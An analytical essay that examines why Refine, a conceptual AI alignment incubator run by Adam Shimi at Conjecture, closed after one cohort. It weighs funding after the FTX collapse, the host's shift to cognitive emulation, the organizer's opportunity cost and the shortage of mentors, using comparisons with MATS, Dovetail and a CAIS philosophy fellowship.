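The LTFF's $4 million was about 5% of what these three funders gave to AI safety in 2024, and its share fell below 1% in 2025. Its parent organization, EA Funds, announced in 2026 that the LTFF is closing, after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with about $1 million and expects most of its grants to be under $150,000. The new fund's founders expect a great deal of new philanthropy from people enriched by AI, and think there will soon be a shortage of organizations able to use the money. If they're right, an incubator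 that wants to start today has a better chance of finding money than one that wanted to continue in 2023, provided it can interest the large funders or the new fund can raise more.

### Programs that went through the same shortage

A general shortage of money doesn't show that a particular program would have failed to get funding. MATS kept growing after the collapse, so the shortage was not enough by itself to close a program. Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that it never took FTX money, though a lot was available in the summer of 2022, when "everyone was getting their project funded". MATS received $316,000 that June from the LTFF, which also funded Refine, and the two programs shared a host in London.

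Kidd also remembers MATS as one of the few projects from that summer to survive. He gives no list or count, and he runs one of the survivors, but if his memory is right, the end of easy funding was probably part of the reason so many others disappeared. He partly credits MATS's survival to his effort to learn how Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, made its decisions, and to choosing mentors through a committee of the experts it would have consulted. Refine had no such tie to Open Philanthropy. MATS therefore shows that an alignment training program could get funding after FTX collapsed, but not that a small conceptual one could.

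Smaller programs are a closer match to the incubators. In December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy, the LTFF gave AI Safety Camp $72,500 for participants' stipends. In March 2023, it gave PIBBSS $100,000 for six additional fellows, after giving it $180,200 in June 2022. It later funded Dovetail's first fellowship in agent foundations. It also kept funding individual conceptual researchers, including Kosoy, who received a two-year, $100,000 grant in April 2023.

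The fund was also still willing to support Refine's participants and its host, Conjecture. Two participants received grants. Bricman got $50,182 in November 2022 for a project on AI safety via debate, and Leake got $30,000 in February 2023 for independent work on formal alignment and agent foundations. Conjecture received $72,827 for a workshop in Japan, although the fund's reviewer had concerns about the company's chief executive.

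Cost might still have been a problem. If the first Refine cohort cost $234,121, a second at the same price would have exceeded the largest grant on the LTFF's public list from November 2022 to April 2023, which was $220,000. But a second cohort could have been cheaper. PIBBSS's six additional fellows cost about $17,000 each, and at that rate five Refine participants would have cost about $83,000. That estimate is probably too low, because adding a fellow to an existing program is cheaper than running a separate one, but it suggests that a modest second cohort was affordable.

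### What Shimi could have known by 24 November

The shortage these LTFF figures describe was only beginning when Shimi made his decision. The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, and the holds became public the following summer. By 24 November he, like everyone in the field, could have guessed that money would be tight, but he probably hadn't been refused any.

The date of Shimi's decision to stop Refine is unknown. Conjecture's retrospective places the end of the cohort "a few weeks ago", so he may have decided in October, before anyone outside FTX knew it was in trouble, or in the two weeks after the bankruptcy. The closest evidence is Open Philanthropy's October grant for the London extension of MATS, which shows that Conjecture had agreed before the collapse to host the program Shimi would soon name as a reason to stop Refine, but not that he had already decided to stop.

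Two weeks after FTX failed, Shimi wrote in the retrospective that his epistemology work was more fundamental and neglected than field-building, "at least in the current climate". The phrase fits better with his point to a commenter that other training programs had become established since he conceived Refine. A loss of funding would, if anything, leave field-building more neglected. He could still have meant funding, since there's less point in training independent researchers if nobody can pay them afterwards. But he doesn't make that argument, and the phrase is too vague to be evidence for it.

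His silence about money counts slightly against it as a cause. FTX would have been an easy excuse, since nobody could have blamed him for its collapse, but he wrote instead that his pilot had failed. However, he was writing for a company that had Bankman-Fried as an investor, and it had good reason not to mention him in that fortnight.

The evidence contradicts the lost-grant explanation and gives almost no support to the lost-investor one. Crowding is harder to dismiss, because Shimi could have been deterred just by expecting a second application to be a struggle. The LTFF's later grants to similar programs suggest that this fear would have been exaggerated, but he couldn't have known about them in November. An October email telling Conjecture that he was stopping would rule out FTX's collapse as a cause, while a draft LTFF application abandoned in mid-November would make the collapse a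 serious candidate.

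## Host organizations that put other work first

A program with money and applicants can still end because of a host pivot, in which its parent organization changes its priorities. Suppose a research company runs a summer school on a grant that covers two summers, and 300 people apply for ten places in the first summer. Over the winter, the directors decide to build a product. They move the school's organizer onto it, cancel the second summer, and return the unspent half of the grant.

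A program that closed because its organizer chose to leave can look much the same from outside as one that closed because its host put other work first. The difference is whether the host would have let someone else run it. Suppose the organizer asks to move to the host's product team. If the directors advertise for a replacement and can't find one, the program ended because she left. If they don't advertise, their priorities also contributed to the closure. A program planned to run only once ends without any change in the host's priorities.

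If a program closed because its host changed priorities, the change should have come before the decision to close, and the program's staff should have moved to the host's new priority. Programs that needed less from the host should have been unaffected by the same change.

### Conjecture's verdict on its first eight months

Shimi was among Conjecture's early staff when the company announced itself on 8 April 2022. LessWrong's entry *Conjecture (org)* lists three initial research directions, which were new ways of thinking about large language models, mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a neural network performs inside), and the history and philosophy of alignment. Shimi's epistemology team presumably worked on the third. Refine was an additional project.

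On 23 November, the day before Shimi's retrospective on Refine appeared, the company published a review of all this work. The forum lists the three founders and a colleague, Chris Scammell, as authors, so the review gives the host's view of Refine separately from Shimi's. Conjecture's leaders judged their own work about as harshly as Shimi judged his pilot, writing that "most of our efforts to date have not made meaningful progress" on alignment (Conjecture, 2022).

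The interpretability team had proposed the polytope as a new basic unit for analyzing neural networks. A polytope is roughly a region of a network's internal states within which the network behaves in a simple way. The leaders said the idea had been of negligible practical use so far. Another group had spent months on a popular post that described language models as simulators, but experienced researchers hadn't found it helpful. The epistemology team had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it". Refine had missed its goal and had turned out better as field-building than as research. Most participants said the main benefit was immersing themselves in the field and better understanding its hard parts.

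By this standard, Refine did no worse than the rest. But the leaders were drafting a single agenda that would combine interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and tools for researchers, and they had just marked three of these four lines of work as failures. Refine was the only one they said outright would not continue. The disappointing pilot can't fully explain why Refine closed, because the same leaders responded to other disappointing results by trying again.

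### One agenda in place of many bets

The leaders said they were narrowing the research to a "unifying agenda" for the time being because funding was limited. They still believed that a larger portfolio of bets offered the best chance of solving alignment, the same belief that had led Shimi to start Refine.

Part of the funding shortage predated the FTX collapse. The leaders wrote that funding for alignment was tight "even before factoring in recent events", and they regretted how much senior staff time had gone into courting the field's usual funders. Anonymous critics later wrote that Conjecture had tried to raise a new round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, had largely failed, and had then turned to venture capital. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates their post to 12 June 2023. Conjecture's executives called the post a hit piece and declined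 to answer it line by line, so they neither confirmed nor denied the fundraising claim.

In the same reply, the executives said that in August 2022 they had shared plans and documents with the FTX Future Fund's team and about fifteen of its outside grantmakers. FTX may therefore have mattered more to Conjecture, Refine's host, than Bankman-Fried's shareholding suggests, because the fund might have provided the money it lacked. Nobody has published what the company asked for, or whether the fund promised anything.

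In November, Conjecture was also setting up a separately branded product arm called Lemma Labs. Its leaders had at first dismissed the idea that AI companies and researchers could coordinate on safety, but they now worked on that directly. They were also hiring for at least nine jobs, including research engineers, a security lead, a head of machine-learning engineering and some unspecified non-technical roles. So the company had money to hire, and there is no sign that it looked for anyone to take over Refine. This fits a pivot, though a generalist mentor for conceptual research is harder to advertise for than an engineer.

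### Cognitive emulation, products and policy

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (25 February 2023) announced the company's new "primary safety proposal and research direction". Developers usually train one very large model and find out afterward what it can do. Conjecture proposed instead to build a system from smaller parts that each imitate a step in human reasoning. The company would keep components that nobody understands to a minimum and track where they are.

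In a system that pays invoices, one part might read the invoice, another compare the amount with the original order, another ask a manager for approval, and the last send the money. If the system pays the wrong supplier, an engineer can find the part that failed. The system also can't do much more than a careful clerk could, a limit Conjecture saw as the main safety benefit. The company admitted that this was a slower path to powerful AI.

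Conjecture took up policy advocacy at the same time, partly because a slower method is little help if competitors build advanced AI first with a dangerous one. In 2023, Connor Leahy, the chief executive, spent a lot of time with British policymakers and journalists, and the company argued for a single international project to develop advanced AI. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products by June. They also reported that many of the interpretability researchers had left after the change of direction, so the company lost early interpretability work as well as Refine.

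A year later, in the anniversary post *Conjecture*, Leahy (2024) wrote that the company was "all in" on cognitive emulation and had its first enterprise customers. He distinguished alignment, making systems want what people want, from control, making them do exactly what they are told. He wrote that nobody had a solution to alignment, so Conjecture was working on control. The sales pitch in Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* is about automating a customer's workflows. By 2024, the company would have had little use for someone Refine had trained to find a new approach to alignment, but Shimi had already closed Refine in 2022.

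### Whether the change came before the decision on Refine

Cognitive emulation almost certainly emerged too late to be the reason Refine closed. Leahy dates the first rough ideas to the late summer of 2022, while the cohort was in session. He remembers them becoming clearer in late 2022 or early 2023, with many technical questions still open, and says the company took another year to be sure of them. The company announced the agenda publicly three months after its announcement about Refine. Its leaders could have settled on the agenda privately in the autumn, but Leahy remembers a slower process, even though he had every reason to present the agenda as far-sighted.

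The company's decision to narrow its work in November is a much more likely explanation for the end of Refine. The company announced both in the same document, so it may have decided them together. Some of the changes had already started. The company's leaders wrote that the interpretability team had learned more in the two months since switching to faster research cycles than in the previous six, which puts the switch around late September, when Refine still had weeks to run. No one has published when either decision became final.

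The leaders blamed the end of Refine only on its missed goal, and cited a lack of money only as a reason for the narrower research. But their wording connects the two decisions. Although they were pleased with their support for other organizations' training programs in London, they added that field-building is "instrumental to alignment but not direct progress". In the retrospective that Conjecture published the next day, Shimi wrote that he had become suspicious of goals "that look as instrumental as this one". He and the leaders had probably discussed this complaint, since they used the same word for it within a day of each other. An outsider can't tell whether the leaders persuaded Shimi, he persuaded them, or they all reached this view together after a hard year.

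London programs that needed only administrative support from Conjecture could survive its change in priorities. Conjecture was the fiscal sponsor of a MATS cohort and of ARENA, a course in machine-learning skills. It provided legal status, a bank account and administrators, while the programs' own staff chose the participants and taught them. Conjecture continued to do this in 2023, after it had announced cognitive emulation. It could provide this support while moving its researchers to other work. Refine needed administrative support too, but above all it needed the time of a researcher who understood the whole problem and had no competing duties.

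If these inferences are right, Shimi stopped running Refine because of his own preference, and nobody else took over because the host had narrowed its priorities. Judging by his stated reasons, Shimi would have stopped even without the host's pivot. The pivot therefore explains at most half of why Refine closed, and the evidence for its role is more indirect.

### What became of the epistemology team

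Shimi gave up Refine for the epistemology team, which the company's leaders already seemed less sure about than he was. They gave the team "full credit" for taking on philosophical questions that few others addressed and wrote that its work had helped clarify the company's strategy. But they also wrote that "comparison is irrelevant" and that the work hadn't yet made progress on the hard problem. A day later, Shimi defended his move by comparing the team's work with field-building, the kind of comparison the leaders had called irrelevant.

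In November, epistemology was still one of the four parts of the planned agenda. In the February announcement, it appears only as something that finished cognitive-emulation systems might one day speed up. Leahy did not name epistemology when he listed what the company had tried in its first two years. His list was interpretability, simulators, "cyborgism" (using language models to extend human researchers' own thinking) and "much more".

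Nobody seems to have announced the end of the team, and its members may have continued the work in private. Conjecture had a strict policy of keeping potentially dangerous ideas secret, so its public posts are an incomplete guide to its research. Those posts did change, though. One Alignment Forum account that had published the team's work on improving research methods later posted podcast transcripts made with Verbalize, Conjecture's transcription product.

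Shimi stayed close to the company's leaders. With Leahy, Alfour and two others, he wrote *The Compendium*, a long public argument that the race to build advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Leahy was promoting it by 22 November 2024, the date of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* and almost exactly two years after the retrospective on Refine. Around that time Shimi still described himself as an epistemologist at Conjecture, but the best-known work with his name on it was now advocacy.

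What happened to the team weakens Shimi's argument for ending Refine, at least in hindsight. He had weighed running more cohorts against pursuing a promising line of research that his employer supported, but within three months that research no longer had a visible place in his employer's plans. He couldn't have known this in November unless the leaders had told him more about their thinking than they told the public.

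If Shimi had instead run a second cohort starting in early January 2023, it would have been about two-thirds of the way through its three months when Conjecture announced cognitive emulation. He had expected to draw its mentors from the epistemology team. Conjecture might still have let him finish the round, and an outside grant could have paid for it, but a third cohort would have had to compete for staff with a company-wide research agenda and a product. Based on these dates, I think Refine would probably have ended after one or two cohorts whatever Shimi decided, though the evidence is thin because the second cohort never ran.

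### The philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran a philosophy fellowship from January to August 2023. It offered $60,000 grants to PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in philosophy, and according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* it ended up supporting professors as well. Fellows were to find an unclear concept in the AI safety literature, analyze it with the methods of academic philosophy, and publish the result so that engineers and decision-makers could use it. Guest speakers included moral philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan of Yale and Hilary Greaves of Oxford, and safety researchers from DeepMind.

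CAIS credits the fellows with eighteen original papers, "soon to be published". Its news list for the fellowship includes thirteen, from February to October 2023, of which nine were drafts and four had come out in journals. The other five may have been unfinished, or finished but left off the list. At least one of the four journal articles, on how language-processing systems represent things, was probably under way before the fellowship, because philosophy journals seldom accept and publish a paper within a few months. Even without the papers in doubt, the fellows produced far more than Dovetail's did, though they had more than twice as long and most of them already knew how to write a philosophy paper.

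Good Ventures lists the grant that paid for the fellowship at $1,433,000 and dates it to February 2023, a month after the fellowship started. Open Philanthropy says the grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them) and prizes for safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference held before the award date.

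The news list names ten philosophers who worked on the papers. If they were the whole cohort, their grants came to $600,000, or about 42% of the total, leaving $833,000 for the workshop, prizes, staff and all other costs. CAIS doesn't appear to have published a breakdown, so it's unclear whether any money remained for a second year. A second cohort of the same size would have needed another $600,000 for the fellows alone. That is far more than the LTFF's typical grant, so CAIS would probably have had to go back to Open Philanthropy.

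### A second cohort that nobody announced or canceled

A CAIS organizer had hoped for a second round of the fellowship, but it never came. The fellowship's page still invites visitors to sign up for "announcements of future programs", and the last item on its news list is from 24 October 2023. CAIS seems never to have announced a second cohort, said there wouldn't be one, or explained why none took place.

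Without a stated reason, the remaining evidence is what a planned one-off and a pivot would each leave behind.

| Trace | Planned one-off | Host pivot | What CAIS left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cohort | Notice that the program will run once | Talk of later cohorts | An organizer hopes to run it again |
| Grant | Covers one round and no more | May leave money over, or a renewal that nobody requests | One grant for several projects, with no breakdown |
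| At the end | Final report on a planned date | A strategy statement, or silence | No final report or strategy statement found |
| Fellowship page | Marked as complete | Out of date | No news since October 2023, sign-up form still there |
| Later programs | No particular pattern | New programs that match the new priorities | A fellowship for economists, lawyers and others in 2026 |

The first row is evidence against the idea that the program was planned as a one-off, and none of the other rows strongly supports that idea. The evidence that the host changed direction is not much stronger. A host that changes direction usually announces it, as Conjecture did at length, and an abandoned web page is just as likely if the only employee who updated it left.

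The center's other activities don't settle the question either. CAIS's *About Us*, a page on the fellowship's site, lists fourteen employees and collaborators, a research team for empirical projects, an online course, several competitions and a workshop at NeurIPS. The center's stated mission was to do technical research and promote safety among machine-learning researchers. Philosophy was a side project from the beginning, so the center could drop it without changing its priorities.

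In June 2023, while the fellows were still at work, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted possible disasters into four categories, including malicious use. Dan Hendrycks had founded the center, so he was interested in the social side of AI risk before the fellowship ended. The 2026 fellowship fits that interest better than the analysis of concepts such as goals and shutdown does. The center may have been turning slowly from philosophy to social science. But the two programs are nearly three years apart, and recruiting economists in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean the center had decided against philosophers in 2023.

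CAIS may also have ended the fellowship because it expected philosophy departments to continue the work. One of its aims was to encourage academic philosophers beyond the first cohort to work on AI safety. CAIS reported that the fellows had received $50,000 to run a workshop for technical and conceptual researchers and had created a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*, with papers due in November 2023. A laboratory at the University of Hong Kong had scheduled a related workshop for March 2024. Most fellows came from universities and could return to teach the subject there, which Refine's participants mostly couldn't. In the autumn of 2023, an organizer could reasonably have concluded that the work would continue without the fellowship. However, nobody at CAIS has written that this was the reason, and the center would benefit if people believed it.

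The most likely explanation may be that the organizers left open the option of a second cohort, other work filled the next year, and nobody ever had to decide whether to run it. This only loosely fits the definition of a host pivot, since the center's priorities may not have changed.

### What the two hosts had in common

Conjecture, a company with investors, and CAIS, a nonprofit that relies on donors, were both small, young organizations led by people from machine learning. Most of their research was empirical, and each took on a conceptual research program as one project among several. Both stopped that program without giving up on training. Conjecture went on sponsoring programs in London, and CAIS later opened another fellowship.

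That similarity is suggestive, but two cases that both ended can't show that host pivots end programs. Young organizations often change direction. Suppose 70% of them do so within eighteen months of starting a program, and that this never affects whether the program continues. There would still be a 49% chance (0.7²) that the hosts of two closed programs had both pivoted. Testing the link would require counting the programs that survived at hosts that changed direction and the programs that closed at hosts that didn't, but there are too few conceptual programs to do this. The CAIS case also may not involve a pivot.

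The PIBBSS fellowship, which has survived, offers a rough check on this explanation because its host, Principles of Intelligence, also took on major new work. *Introducing PIRAMID* announces an internal research division with three teams that applies statistical physics to interpretability. This is about as big a change for a fellowship organization as a product arm was for Conjecture, yet the fellowship continues, so new priorities at the host were evidently not enough to end it.

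The difference may lie in whether a program continues by default. Principles of Intelligence grew out of its fellowship, so its staff, funders and reputation all depend on a next round, and someone would have to decide to end it. At Conjecture and CAIS, someone had to propose the next round, find the money and win staff time from the host's main work, and if nobody did, the program ended without a decision.

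## Organizer workload, burnout and the supply of mentors

If a program continues only when someone pushes for another round, it matters a lot why that person stops. Shimi was both Refine's organizer and its only mentor, so his leaving was enough to end it. Organizers stop for at least three reasons that are easy to confuse. They may be burned out, they may be able to continue but prefer to spend the time on other work, or they may want to continue but be unable to find enough mentors for the participants.

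### How to tell them apart

Suppose a woman runs a three-month program for eight people and there is no second round. If she burned out, her retrospective might mention illness, a long leave or months of working every weekend, and applicants might remember postponed deadlines and unanswered emails. If she preferred other work, her retrospective would compare the program with her new job, which she would start soon after the program ended. If there were too few mentors, she would write about strong applicants she turned away and researchers who declined to supervise them, and participants would complain about too little feedback.

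Asking what would have saved the program also helps explain why it closed. A deputy and two months' rest might have kept an organizer who was burned out, but not one who wanted to do research instead. A successor would have solved that problem. Three extra supervisors would have helped only if the organizer still wanted to run the program.

The explanations overlap most when one person is both the organizer and the only mentor. A shortage of mentors then means more work for that person, which may exhaust them and certainly leaves less time for their research. One retrospective can therefore show signs of all three problems.

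### Burnout

Shimi didn't report exhaustion in his retrospective. When he wrote that aiming Refine properly at its target "would require more effort", he was referring to a future program. He listed having "got a crash course in management" among the program's good results, along with the participants' better productivity and the "great moments" the group had shared. The hardship he discussed was that of independent research, which he wanted future participants to be able to tolerate.

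He opened the piece with a line from Marcus Aurelius that begins "If you seek tranquility, do less" and goes on to recommend doing what is essential. The epigraph above it comes from Mike Acton's *How much time should I spend coding versus managing?* Both suit someone choosing between two jobs, though epigraphs are only weak evidence of what a writer was thinking.

The program also ran to its planned length, and Conjecture published the retrospective within weeks of its end. Shimi must have been busy, because he was leading the epistemology team while he ran Refine. But a heavy workload doesn't necessarily mean burnout, and he chose to return to demanding work. He didn't mention exhaustion, but he would have been unlikely to admit it on his employer's website, so this is only weak evidence that he wasn't burned out.

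In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Dovetail's founder, Alex Altair, admitted that he couldn't follow all his fellows' technical work and had stopped reading every conversation on the group's chat server. Although he had more work than he could do well, he still wanted to continue. He wrote that he was extending the fellowship by four months, and that thinking about mathematical research feels more natural to him than eating and sleeping. Before his grant arrived, he had been paying one of the future fellows with his own money.

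Two accounts are a poor sample, and published retrospectives probably understate how often organizers burn out, because those who do may never write one. Nobody has given a reason why the CAIS philosophy fellowship stopped, so burnout there is possible but unsupported.

### Opportunity cost

Opportunity cost explains Refine's closure much better. Shimi called spending so much of his time on field-building "a bad bet", and the research he preferred was under way before he decided to stop running the program.

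Saying that an organizer left because he preferred other work explains little, since nearly everyone who leaves a job voluntarily prefers something else, including organizers who are exhausted. The explanation is only informative if it includes why the other work looked better. Shimi said he was a poor field-builder and had a promising research plan of his own.

Altair faced the same choice in early 2025 but, after leading his first fellowship, moved slightly toward the view that he should "just do the leading instead of the object-level research". He reported that he had not produced a result in three years of research. If he was right, he gave up less by leading others than someone who believed, as Shimi did, that he had an approach to the whole problem.

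Incubators for conceptual research need a mentor who understands the alignment problem well enough to judge unfamiliar ideas, and such a person usually has ideas of their own to pursue. Mentoring takes time from that work, and the better the mentor, the more research is lost. Apprenticeship programs reduce this conflict because participants help with the mentor's own research. Altair recruited fellows partly for this reason, but Shimi asked his participants to find their own directions, so mentoring them did little to advance his research.

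When an organizer leaves for better work, finding someone to take over the program is hard. The best evidence for this comes from Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run programs for people entering AI safety. In April 2026 they argued that the field has a greater shortage of people who run things than of researchers. They counted about 20 research fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected that year, and roughly seven programs for everyone else, with about 300 participants expected. They had heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a role such as program manager may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom five or fewer meet the core requirements.

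Kairos and Constellation were advertising a new residency for these people, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. They also wrote that there used to be a steadier supply of people aiming for such jobs, which suggests that replacing an organizer was easier when Refine closed in 2022. But Shimi's successor would have had to run the program and also understand conceptual alignment well enough to criticize five unrelated ideas.

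### Why a new theoretical direction is hard to supervise

A mentor in an apprenticeship program gives feedback on questions she has studied for years. If a participant proposes a lemma, she may remember that a colleague tried it and where the proof failed. No mentor has that experience with a direction the participant has just invented. The mentor has to learn how the participant describes the problem, and then decide whether that description matches real systems, before she can say whether the lemma is worth proving.

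The skills involved are also rarely found in one person. In its description of a 2026 agent-foundations stream (a group of participants under one mentor or team), MATS says that an applicant's fit is roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. If each skill were rated from 1 to 10, someone with 9 in philosophy and 1 in mathematics would score 9, while someone with 5 in each would score 25. A strong philosopher may struggle to produce or check the proofs, and a strong mathematician may not see which theorems matter. Supervisors need both skills too, at a higher level than the applicants.

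In July 2022, Shimi wrote that using generalist mentors would avoid overusing "the scarce resource of conceptual researchers". If five specialists had each mentored one participant for a day a week during the ten weeks of research, they would have spent 400 hours (5 × 8 × 10). Shimi instead asked five established researchers to look at some of the work at the end. If each spent a day on this, it took 40 hours in total.

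However, Shimi did most of the work that the specialists were spared. Generalist mentors save scarce time only if their own time is less scarce than the specialists'. Shimi was also a conceptual researcher, and by November he no longer thought his time was less scarce.

### Mentors at MATS

MATS publishes the best figures on mentor supply, and overall they don't appear to show a shortage. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) give figures for two cohorts. MATS announced the third set for summer 2026.

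| Cohort | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of participants at MATS doubled in three years, while the number of mentors grew almost sevenfold. MATS tells participants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which came to an average minimum of 1.2 hours a week per mentor in summer 2026. The hours were surely not divided evenly, since some mentors share participants. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most participants weekly and help them plan and overcome obstacles. An established researcher can therefore mentor someone there without having to run a program.

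Theory is a small part of this. The autumn 2026 theory track has seven streams, and only one is in agent foundations. The others cover the Alignment Research Center's mathematical explanations of neural networks, singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of how models learn), formal methods for security, interpretability, AI welfare, and ways to improve human reasoning and foresight. The AI welfare stream is also conceptual, as is at least part of the Alignment Research Center's work. Several of the others involve a good deal of coding or experiments.

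MATS's single theory stream in 2026 may reflect what the program wanted as much as which mentors were available. In its review of summer 2023, MATS described itself as principally a program for prosaic alignment, which means aligning the kinds of systems that developers build today. It wrote that projects that frequently "touch reality" often have the highest expected value. It also supported more speculative work that summer, including agent foundations, mainly as exploration that might help the field find a new paradigm and partly as a hedge.

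In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that organizations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can take only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, even when there is money for more, so organizations hire people who need almost no supervision. This shortage is compatible with MATS's long list of mentors, because giving someone an hour a week for a summer is much easier than managing a junior employee all year. Refine's ten weeks of constant feedback were closer to managing an employee.

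Some evidence suggests that the supply of mentors is not the only limit on how many people programs accept. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and that many still take fewer people than they have room for. But "room" could refer to desks or budget, and mentors may leave places empty because they don't want to spend their time on weaker applicants. Neither finding is specific to conceptual research, where a participant probably needs more of a mentor's attention.

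### Dovetail's four fellows and four projects

Altair supervised several theoretical projects by himself in Dovetail's first fellowship, and his own level as a mentor limited whom he could accept. He advertised the fellowship in September 2024, received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow joined automatically from a project Altair had led at AI Safety Camp. He rejected people whose mathematics was too weak, but also people whose mathematics or career was so advanced that he didn't think he could help them.

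Lack of money did not limit the supervision, since Altair's $60,000 LTFF grant went further than he expected. By mid-February 2025, he had spent about $24,000 on fellows' pay at $25 an hour, and $3,840 on the website, illustrations, copy-editing and recorded talks. That left about $32,000. He expected the extension to bring total spending to about $60,000, leaving little or nothing for his own salary, although the LTFF had allowed him to take the whole grant as salary.

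Altair wanted fellows to work on what interested them most, so he let them choose, and all four ended up on different projects. As a result, they collaborated less, and he found the projects hard to follow and was less useful to the fellows. He wrote that he did not seem able to keep up with four people's technical work, "even when I am the one giving them the project". In hindsight, he thought some fellows would have been just as happy on other topics and could have worked together. He also wished he had asked them to present their projects to each other a few weeks in, because the weekly group meetings were mostly quick check-ins.

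The fellows wrote eight posts. Four were explainers of existing research, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas the fellows had not yet formalized. Altair values explainers, partly because writing one is a good way to learn, but he concedes that they take time away from producing new results.

Dovetail then changed how it used its mentors. According to *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead the next group together, with four to six members, or two or three per leader. The group would meet two to five times a week. Dovetail also listed concrete problems in the advertisement, such as extending a known theorem to several time steps, and paid shortlisted applicants £200 to write a proposal. Fellows could suggest their own topics within Dovetail's program. The cohort finished in early 2026 with public talks, which Dovetail scheduled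 one at a time, partly because there were too many for one day. At least two of the first five concerned world models, the internal pictures of the environment that an agent may need to act well.

When it advertised the next round, Dovetail (2026) called the nature of world models "a running theme" and offered a one-page description of each suggested problem. A leader who knows the theme can follow several such projects at once. Pay rose from a full-time equivalent of £36,000 to £62,400, but fellows had to live in Britain and finish by mid-August 2026, and any extension depended on funding. Dovetail eased its mentor problem by adding a second leader and narrowing its range of topics, but it still depended on grants.

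### Three months or six weeks to get started

After leading two groups, Altair estimated that it takes about three months to bring a newcomer up to speed in agent foundations. Later advertisements gave an estimate of about six weeks. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because the first fellows may have worked part-time. Their $24,000 paid for about 960 hours, or 240 hours each, which is six weeks at 40 hours a week. But the later fellowship also accepts half-time fellows, so its six weeks might not be full-time either. The estimate may also have fallen because Dovetail became better at teaching.

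Even on the shorter estimate, a fellow in a ten-week program has only four weeks left for research. Dovetail says results take longer than ten weeks but still asks for some kind of write-up. MATS likewise expects many of its theory fellows to keep refining their results after the program ends.

A long start-up makes mentors harder to recruit, because they have to teach for weeks before any research begins. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week on a participant, and the start-up takes six weeks. If the participant leaves at week ten, the mentor has spent 20 hours for four weeks of research, or five hours per week of research. If the participant stays for a year, the mentor has spent 104 hours for 46 weeks of research, or under two and a half hours per week of research. Dovetail treats its ten weeks as a trial for a possible longer stay. MATS offers extensions of six to twelve months, and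 accepted roughly 80% of those who applied for one in recent cohorts, according to MATS. Refine instead offered help with grant applications and jobs, so Shimi's teaching would mostly benefit someone else.

Some newcomers need less than three months. Two of Refine's five participants already knew the field well, and a philosopher studying moral duties needs less mathematics than someone working on agent foundations.

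### How many participants one mentor can serve

A simple formula gives a rough answer. A mentor has H hours a week for the program and spends G of them on group meetings. Each participant needs M hours of individual meetings and P hours of reading and preparation. The number of participants is then

(H − G) / (M + P),

rounded down. The two-hour group meeting and the one-hour individual meeting come from MATS's agent-foundations stream. The other figures are guesses. They assume that a separate new direction needs two hours of meetings and three hours of reading a week, because the mentor can't rely on what she already knows.

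| Mentor and program | H | G | M | P | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, one day a week, shared agenda | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Specialist, one day a week, separate directions | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Generalist, half-time, separate directions | 20 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Generalist, full-time, separate directions | 30 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The full-time generalist has 30 hours rather than 40 because selection, planning and administration take the rest. Reading time has the largest effect on how many people the generalist can serve, which falls from nine to four if a new direction needs five hours of reading instead of one.

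Dovetail provides a rough check on these numbers. Altair struggled with four separate projects. That would be expected if he could give the program half of each week, but a mentor with the whole week free should be able to handle more. He didn't publish his hours, so his experience can't make the numbers more precise. By contrast, MATS says that Neel Nanda has mentored about 60 participants so far. He did so over several years and in interpretability, where experiments give participants a good deal of feedback without him.

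On these assumptions, one full-time generalist could support about five participants. Refine had five, and Shimi also had a research team to lead. Refine might have needed six cohorts to produce one radically new agenda, which would have kept a single mentor away from research for about eighteen months. It is therefore hard to tell how much Shimi's complaint about effort and his preference for research were due to the lack of a second mentor.

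### Whether a second mentor would have saved Refine

The evidence that a mentor shortage led Refine to close is mixed. Refine had only one mentor, and Shimi had called conceptual researchers scarce in July, before the decision to stop. But he didn't name the shortage as a reason for stopping. Dovetail had a similar problem and survived, so having too few mentors was not enough by itself to close a program.

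Dovetail could let one mentor follow more people by narrowing its range of topics, which a group with a shared agenda can do with little loss. Narrowing Refine's topics would have turned it into an apprenticeship program, which Shimi had set it up to avoid. His only option was to add generalist mentors. A second generalist would have halved his hours and could have taken over when he left, but he mentions no other mentor in his retrospective.

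The extra mentor would also have had to want the job. Anyone qualified would have faced Shimi's choice between their own research and five other people's, so more qualified people would not necessarily have meant more mentors. Paying mentors well might have helped, and so might a program long enough for participants to become collaborators, but both would have cost more than three months of stipends.

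Mentor supply matters much less for the philosophy fellowship at CAIS. Its fellows were trained philosophers, so they mainly needed an introduction to AI safety and some expert comments, which visiting researchers could provide in a few hours. A second cohort would have needed an organizer at CAIS, but probably not a full-time mentor.

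## Whether funders preferred research with quick, measurable results

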